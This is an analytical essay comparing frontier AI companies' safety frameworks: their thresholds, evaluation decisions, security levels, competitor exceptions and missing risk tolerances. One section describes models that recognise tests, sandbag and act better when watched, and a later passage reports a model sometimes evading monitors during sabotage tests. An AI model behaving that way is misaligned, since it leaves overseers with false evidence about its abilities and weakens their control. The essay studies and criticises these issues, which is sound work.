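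Insiders make the final decision at all three companies. At Anthropic, specialist teams wrote the report on Opus 4.6, a separate team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, but can also decide without the group's input. The board can reverse a decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Google DeepMind says "the appropriate governance function" approves risk, but does not name the people in it.

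Internal critics can catch bad reasoning, and the people who know a model best usually work at the company. But the executives who make the final decision are also responsible for releasing products, which is a conflict of interest when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include stronger filters against misuse and better security for the model's weights. The company had not determined that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring these protections was an earlier version of Anthropic's current threshold for non-novel weapons, and it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

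Nearly all of the evidence came from biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which did the nuclear tests, gave the company only summary results.

In the main experiment, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

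| Test | Mark chosen by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People's written plans, with and without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× |
| Long virology tasks done by the model | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
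| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Workable or evasive designs, but none that was both |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The main experiment measured a factor of 2.53, on the safe side of the 2.8 mark, but the groups were very small. If the 13-point spread that Anthropic gives for each group is a standard deviation, a rough calculation puts the 95% range for the true factor at about 1.8 to 3.6, with 2.8 well inside it. Anthropic was right to call the result too close to rule out the danger.

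The trial could help to clear a model, but it could hardly have shown that one was dangerous, because no model could have reached the upper mark of 5×. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a factor of only 4. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75.

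The other results were mixed. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had already beaten the experts' average on the virology questions, and Anthropic had released it with ordinary protections, so beating that average was clearly not enough to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Outside specialists who questioned Opus 4 at length thought it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but found that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

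Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Opus 4 because the model might have crossed the threshold, though the company was still studying whether it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 did not need them.

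This is how a precautionary rule should work, but the circumstances made it easier to follow. Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to put the new protections on its next top model, partly to gain practice with them. A company whose safeguards were months from ready would have been under much more pressure to find that its model was below the threshold.

### Test scores and real laboratories

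Anthropic acknowledged that written plans were a much weaker measure than real attempts, whose success also depends on materials, persistence and *tacit knowledge* (practical skill learned by doing). It was unsure how much tacit knowledge mattered, and some experts it consulted thought others overrated it as a barrier.

Hong and colleagues provided better evidence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

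Models from about the same time beat expert virologists on written questions and helped people more than double their scores on written plans. Those scores evidently did not translate into comparable success in the lab, which makes Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 look more cautious than it did at the time.

The models may still have helped novices modestly, since a trial of this size can miss a small benefit. The trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Similarly, laboratory tests that find no evidence of danger have not necessarily ruled it out.

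### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026, it was harder to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold. That threshold, which Anthropic has since replaced, covered a model able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic had originally planned to rule this out with an easier test, on the reasoning that a model could not replace a researcher if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

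That argument works only while models fail the easier test. Opus 4.6 passed most of the thresholds on short tasks. On one task, where the threshold was a 100-fold speed-up, an experimental set-up achieved 427-fold, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the decision. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up on that task with about 40 hours of expert work.

Because the tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the improvements expected soon in the software around it. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, according to the system card as quoted in the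 newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The survey is better evidence than it first appears, because these employees had used the model for real research and a model can double someone's output without being able to do the whole job. But only 16 people answered, and even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a unanimous answer would be compatible with about one in six of all staff disagreeing. They were also judging their own employer's product, and the range of their productivity estimates, from 30% to 700%, suggests that they had very different experiences of the model or different ideas of what productivity meant.

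Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that the threshold had been crossed was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR reviewed the company's reasoning in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and also found that the conclusion rested primarily on the survey. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that the company was right to release the model, but that the process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. He also thought that every other company's system was worse.

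Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty when it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. It promised to write a report on the *sabotage risk* of every more capable frontier model, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic put this risk at "very low but not negligible".

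The disputed finding had little practical effect. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 already had the security, and the sabotage report, published within days of the release, was meant to meet the standard for that case. Applying the stronger requirements early is a good way to handle a threshold that nobody can measure well, but it works only when the company is able to do so that soon.

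### Models that recognise a test

All of this depends on a model behaving in a test much as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This makes the lower bound on its abilities even less informative. The model might also behave unusually well when testers are looking for deception, which can make an untrustworthy model look safe.

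If a model has learned to be more cautious in obviously artificial situations, its behaviour in a test will be a poor guide to its behaviour with customers, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic tried to address this in its assessment of Opus 4.6 by suppressing the patterns inside the model that represent being tested, then checking its behaviour again. The checks covered deception, flattery, harmful conduct as an agent, and biology knowledge. The company separately looked for sandbagging on tests of dangerous abilities and tried to estimate how often the model recognised a test without saying so.

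If a model behaves worse once researchers suppress its awareness of the test, the original result was too favourable. Unchanged behaviour is somewhat reassuring, but only if the researchers found the patterns behind that awareness and suppressed them fully.

If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on tests, OpenAI will either find a testing method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. The second option is safer in principle, but OpenAI's framework gives no method for calculating the estimate. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard on misaligned systems, because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

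### Claude Mythos 5.2 and advance warning

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its upper biology threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. The company already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

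Alert thresholds and buffers give warning when models become more capable in small steps, because some model will land between the alert and the danger threshold. A large enough jump from one model to the next would skip that zone, and the company would learn of the danger only after it had built the more capable model.

The upper threshold is also unusually hard to test. In 2025, Anthropic used a set of "creative biology" questions as a rough indication of whether a model could help to design something new. There was no human baseline yet, but the questions' makers guessed that experts would score about 10%. Sonnet 3.7 seemed to have exceeded that already, and Anthropic did not know where to set a passing mark. Testers could see whether each model was better than the last, but not how far it was from the threshold. Anthropic worried that a series of small improvements would hide the moment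 when a model crossed it.

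## What a crossed threshold requires, and the exceptions

When a company concludes that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it must protect the model against misuse and theft and explain why it considers the remaining risk tolerable. The level of protection required depends on the company and the danger. Only OpenAI plainly requires itself to halt development, and only at its upper threshold.

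| Threshold | Protection against harm | Security for the weights | When the company must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | ASL-3 | No rule |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses | ASL-3 | No rule |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | An account of abilities, monitoring and risk in its Risk Reports | None stated | No rule |
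| Anthropic, automated research | Logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards | Research into much stronger security | In two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | OpenAI's High controls | Before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical | The same test, applied during development too | No standard in version 2 | Halt development until a standard exists |
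| Google DeepMind, misuse CCLs | Safeguards that bring risk to "an acceptable level", and a safety case | Level 2+ recommended | Before external release |
| Google DeepMind, research CCLs | The same | Level 3 or 4 recommended | Before external release and high-risk internal use |

OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm in the planned release. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a score it must reach. OpenAI accepts three arguments that malicious users will not cause the harm: they cannot get the dangerous help from the model, monitors would catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. One good argument is enough for each way the model could cause harm, so OpenAI could release a model that rarely refuses anything if the company vetted users well. At the High threshold for automated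 research, OpenAI requires only security controls.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections centre on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The company also controls which trusted users are exempt from screening, and pays outsiders who find ways around it. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more topics, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. This is a small step up, given that the threshold concerns weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends much stronger safeguards, which even well-funded, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably.

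A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Google DeepMind requires one when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, but not at the lower Tracked Capability Levels. OpenAI's framework has no such requirement, although in September 2026 the company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to making an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of a model able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic now recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" when a model reaches the company's automated research threshold, but it doesn't promise to make one itself.

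### Security for the weights

Refusals and monitoring offer little protection if the weights are easy to steal. RAND, an American research institute, has a five-level security scale based on how capable an attacker a company can withstand. Google DeepMind added its own level, 2+.

| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop | Use in the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Google DeepMind's starting point for level 2+ |
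| 2+ | Also insiders and well-resourced groups that are not states | Google DeepMind's CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Google DeepMind's CCL for accelerated AI research |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies | Google DeepMind's CCL for fully automated research; Anthropic's advice to the industry on novel weapons and automated research |
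| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | None |

Level 2+ addresses some of the same attackers as level 3 but does not promise the full level 3 standard. Google's examples include background checks, a team that watches for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour. At level 3 it would add measures to stop anyone from reaching the weights alone, and at level 4 it would isolate the weights further and harden its data centres. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but leaves the concrete measures open, so these are only examples.

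Google DeepMind's reasons for stopping at 2+ for biological weapons are not fully convincing. It argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated theft, but a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them for others to use. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that states might want the model, but thinks the harm to innovation from stronger security is probably not justified, partly because defenders can automate their work too.

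OpenAI lists security practices such as encryption, strict limits on access, constant monitoring and independent audits, but it does not use RAND's scale or say which attackers these practices should defeat. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic excluded them in May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights and that attackers were more likely to find a general way around the model's refusals.

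### What the standards forbid

The frameworks do forbid some releases. OpenAI may not release a model at the High biology threshold until it has assessed the model's safeguards, and Google DeepMind may not release a model at a Critical Capability Level until its internal reviewers accept the safety case. Neither company may release a model it has judged too dangerous.

It is much harder to find a level of danger that the wording rules out, because none of the standards states a probability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The method did improve, because OpenAI now tests each safeguard separately. It used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. But it does not publish the scores that safeguards must reach,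 and it describes its long list of possible safeguards as illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company gives no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair reading of the text, though the process still forces staff to write down their reasons.

Google DeepMind's "acceptable level" of risk is even looser, because the company says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". The company could therefore accept more risk from a very useful model than from a less useful one.

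OpenAI's strictest rule has a similar weakness. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no Critical standard, so OpenAI decides what to specify and when the halt can end. It must also sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so the decision again depends on the same undefined phrase.

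The release of Astra in September 2026 shows how this works. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor. The company judged that Astra's safeguards, which also included monitoring and restricted access to advanced hacking abilities, sufficiently minimised the risk. On the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. Nobody could have worked out from the framework whether a refusal rate of 91.5% was enough, or whether 80% would have been. The decision may still have been right, since no single safeguard has to be perfect.

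### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A company that cannot build adequate safeguards in time can keep such a promise only by pausing.

Anthropic's framework has had an exception since its first version in 2023, which reserved the right to loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception considerably. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also have had to make the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund, of the research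 organisation GovAI, conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, but that it let people believe the promise to pause was binding.

Version 3.0 removed the promise in February 2026. It also moved RAND level 4 security from the company's own future obligations to the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to start from strong future safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

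Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And Anthropic expected some of the later safeguards to be impossible without help from others. It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

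Williams and Freund add that if crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a strong incentive to decide that its model has not crossed it. Without a required pause, staff can admit more freely that a model is dangerous, but the admission has less effect because the company may carry on anyway.

Anthropic has replaced the promise with a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company will report whether it meets these goals, but it says they are not hard commitments. It also says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

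### Exceptions for what competitors do

A model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what other companies' models already pose. It may be small if a competitor's model already gives terrorists the same help. All three companies allow themselves to consider marginal risk, under different conditions.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

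Those conditions do restrict OpenAI. Suppose an attacker tries two equally useful models, and the competitor's safeguards fail half the time. If OpenAI's fail one time in ten, independently of the competitor's, the attacker's chance of success rises from 50% to 55%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they also failed almost half the time, the chance would be nearly 75%. OpenAI could not do that under an honest reading of "meaningfully increase". The exception makes most sense when the competitor's model has almost no protection, because the attacker would then succeed anyway.

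The framework also contains a less conspicuous allowance. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and their protections. OpenAI attaches none of the three conditions to this judgement, so it could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a competitor without announcing any adjustment.

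Google DeepMind has no separate exception, because it already takes other public models into account when it decides whether misuse risk is acceptable. It doesn't have to announce that it has done so or keep its safeguards stronger than a competitor's. It may also accept security below the recommended level if its protection matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models. Two companies with equally poor security could each meet that test because their protection matches.

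At Anthropic, using the exception mainly requires extra disclosure and approval. If the company believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors', the benefits of its continued work, and how it has pressed for regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the Risk Report alone. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must approve it.

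This is the most transparent of the three arrangements because Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. But the company has no obligation to stop, however high the absolute risk is.

### Anthropic's three competitor-dependent commitments

Anthropic still promises to hold back in certain circumstances. Two of its three commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

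If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have, or are about to have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection before it continues.

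The remaining commitment covers a single safeguard and applies regardless of how capable the model is. If a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Neither commitment to delay would apply in the case that worries Anthropic most, where three companies are close to automating AI research and one of them is reckless. As one of the two careful companies, Anthropic would have no clear lead, and it could not say that all its competitors were safe. The commitments also would not apply to a model that could help make novel biological weapons but could not automate research. Where neither commitment applies, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the choice with the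 company.

The burden of proof also favours going ahead. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic bases its new policy on the claim that frontier AI is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. Some of the argument's premises are much better supported than others.

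The argument for these exceptions begins with the claim that society faces the combined risk from all developers, so one careful company cannot make the world safe. This is plainly true for misuse, because a terrorist whom one chatbot refuses can try another. It is less persuasive for misalignment. If a company's own model sabotages safety research, the sabotage still does harm even if a competitor's model is equally untrustworthy. Google DeepMind's framework reflects this difference by listing competitors' models among its considerations for misuse but not among those for automated research and misalignment. OpenAI's exception, by contrast, also covers automated research.

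The argument also requires strong safeguards to be burdensome enough that careless companies gain an advantage by skipping them. There is good evidence that they are. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for the company's new internal monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 manageable but cites RAND's judgement that level 5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. That is a strong reason not to promise level 5, but Anthropic moved level 4 into its recommendations, and RAND's judgement is a weaker reason for dropping that commitment.

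Anthropic also predicted that some competitors would go ahead without strong safeguards and that no government would stop them in time. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it on the grounds that sufficient regulation did not look likely and that even ASL-3 had taken great effort to put in place. They agree that the problem is real, but reply that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

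Anthropic then argues that a company which paused alone would fall behind, so the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. How far it fell behind would depend on the length of the pause. OpenAI slowed some of Astra's training for several weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released the model in September, so a company can evidently survive a short delay, though perhaps not one of a year or more. Williams and Freund also point out that a pause could change what others do, because it would credibly signal that a leading company thought the danger was serious.

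The weakest premise is that the good the company does by staying at the frontier outweighs the harm its own models do. Anthropic says that if it left the frontier, it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. It may be right, but it has an obvious commercial interest in believing so, and no developer would stop if they all reasoned this way.

Together, the premises make a good case against promising to pause for as long as it takes, whatever anyone else does, but they do not rule out more limited promises. Anthropic could commit to a pause of fixed length, for example, or to minimum spending on its safety goals, which Williams and Freund suggest.

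Karnofsky has called the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in version 3. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They preferred the open change because using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They were also less troubled than others because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If they were right, the new policy is more honest, but it still removes a promise that some people may have relied on.

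### Sliding together

Critics of OpenAI's exception think relative standards start a race to the bottom. When OpenAI introduced the exception in April 2025, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said that competitive pressure rather than safety governed its decisions (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up.

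Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 99%, 90% and 60% of attacks. If the first two need only do better than the weakest, both can weaken theirs to just above 60%, and the third has no reason to improve. A newcomer that stops 30% then lowers the minimum for everyone. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, provided the company measures from a fixed starting point and not from its last adjustment. Google DeepMind's wording does less to prevent it because it doesn't require the company to stay ahead.

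An absolute standard would stop the slide only if companies kept to it under pressure, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 is evidence that they may not. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use that decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Two months later, Meta softened its promise to stop development over a critical risk. Meta's announcement does not show that it was following Anthropic, and the two companies may have been responding to the same competition.

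## The argument that the thresholds are too high

Some critics who say the danger thresholds are too high think that the companies count only the largest harms. Others object that no company says how much risk it will accept, that faulty tests let dangerous models through, or that a company rewrites a threshold when its models get close to it. The evidence is strongest for the complaint about accepted risk and more mixed for the others. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold it had reworded twice since February.

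### Harms that fall below a threshold

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model makes mass-casualty attacks slightly easier, adding one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people. The expected toll rises by 0.01 × 5,000, or 50 deaths a year. Suppose also that specialists judge the model's help to be just short of "significant" or "meaningful", the words Anthropic and OpenAI use in their biology thresholds. The model would then cross no threshold, so neither company's framework would call for stronger safeguards.

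An attack of this size would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which starts at thousands of deaths. But the company's thresholds are defined by what a model can do, so a high expected death toll does not by itself cross one. The expected toll is also easy to overlook, because no attack would happen in 99 years out of 100.

Small risks add up across companies. If five companies each released a model like this one, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack within ten years would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for this kind of growth, in which each model adds too little risk to cross a threshold.

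The forum also cites the UK government's National Risk Register, which seems to set a lower threshold for catastrophe than Anthropic does. Under the register, an event is catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, so the attack in the example might not qualify.

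Anthropic's lack of a threshold for cyberattacks may have the same cause. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it odd that the company still left cyber risks out of its core threats in August 2026. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought in practice the company had to deal with them.

Lower thresholds would have drawbacks, though. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same biological knowledge can help people discover drugs or build weapons, so safeguards against weapons development can also get in the way of drug discovery. If one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, a filter that catches 99% of those requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest will block about 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one. That may be justified for a model that could really help someone build a weapon.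 On a much weaker model, the filter would block just as many harmless requests and prevent far less harm.

Anthropic's precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4 may have been unnecessary, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices from models of that period.

Some safeguards still apply to a model that is below every threshold. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it addresses less extreme dangers through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. But the safety framework does not set a minimum strength for these measures.

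Google DeepMind answers the complaint most directly, because its Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) require an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches the level for severe harm. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a researcher at GovAI welcomed this earlier step and recommended that other companies consider something similar.

The same researcher noted that Google DeepMind's two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in how severe the harm must be. Since the company gives no figures for either, nobody can say which level, if any, would cover the model in the example. The company also has no TCL for cyberattacks or manipulation. The TCLs are still a useful step, since both of OpenAI's levels start from severe harm.

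### How much risk is acceptable?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI looked for clearer limits in the frameworks of twelve companies. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each framework on every criterion, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and took a weighted average.

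Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so much of the shortfall came from practices that at least one other AI company had already put in writing.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Meta had described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, and xAI had set figures of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage for misuse involving weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But both described only severity, and no company combined severity with probability. None explained how it had arrived at its tolerance or set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a 1% limit on successful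 attempts to get around them.

The study has important limits. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all replaced the versions in the study, although none of the new versions gives a probability either. Scoring takes judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check the scoring. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, and young industries can be expected to do badly on it.

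The criteria cover whether a framework contains a clear threshold, but not whether the company has set it at the right level. The researchers acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds too high to catch dangerous abilities before release. Their study is good evidence that companies do not state a risk tolerance, but it cannot show whether their thresholds are too high.

Regulators in other dangerous industries do set numerical risk targets. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that, for people near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. It also uses a working target of less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year of severe core damage. American and European regulators want any catastrophic system failure on a large passenger aircraft to have an average probability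 of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

Regulators based the aviation figure on past accident rates. Serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in every ten million flight hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion flight hours for each.

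AI companies have no such accident record. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this is why their estimates are mostly qualitative or based on experts' opinions, whereas nuclear engineers can often use components' past failure rates. Aviation regulators also deal mainly with unintentional failures, while AI companies worry a great deal about attackers, who change their methods when one stops working.

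These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure for the chance of an AI-assisted attack, but weaker reasons for not setting a risk tolerance, because a company doesn't need to measure the risk to decide how much it would accept.

Once a company has a limit, even a rough estimate can settle some cases. Suppose a company will accept one expected death a year from a model, and its experts put the added yearly chance of the 5,000-death attack anywhere between 0.1% and 3%. That is 5 to 150 expected deaths a year, so even the lowest estimate is over the limit. If the limit were 50, the estimates would fall on both sides of it, and the company would have to say whether it needed proof of danger or proof of safety.

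The forum also says that companies should not decide alone how to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers, because the choice depends on society's values. That is reasonable, but in practice a company makes this choice every time it releases a model. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it picks, which makes the tolerance hard for outsiders to examine.

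*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports how far 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues ran the survey in autumn 2024 and invited 379 people. Respondents generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds one. They also agreed that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

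Respondents reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold or how many levels there should be, and some doubted that thresholds were the right tool at all. The questionnaire offered eight qualities a threshold might have, including "quantitative". The researchers list several qualities that respondents generally agreed on, such as being verifiable, enforceable and able to withstand future changes, but "quantitative" is not among them.

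The survey supports outside involvement more clearly than numbers. It covered thresholds in general and did not test whether any company's thresholds were too high. The researchers warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, and only 116 people finished the questionnaire.

### Dangerous models that pass their tests

A well-placed threshold is of little use if a company fails to notice that a model has crossed it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies leave far too little margin for this mistake. They wrote the essay for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superhuman AI. They believe that building superhuman AI now would most likely end in disaster, but their argument about testing does not depend on that belief.

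They start from the point that test results give only a lower bound on a model's ability. They then quote the frameworks and add the words they think the companies left out. For example, where Google DeepMind described its protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they inserted "we assess to" before "pose". The added words matter because a dangerous model gets none of those protections if its tests don't reveal the danger.

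Tests that underestimate a model's ability can raise a threshold in practice. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 on some scale, and tests may reveal as little as 80% of a model's real ability. A company that waits for a score of 100 might not act until the real ability had reached 125 (100 ÷ 0.8). To be sure of acting in time, it would have to act at a score of 80.

The chance of making at least one mistake also grows with the number of models and dangers a company has to test. If a company had a 5% chance of missing each threshold crossing, independently of the others, it would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten crossings (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

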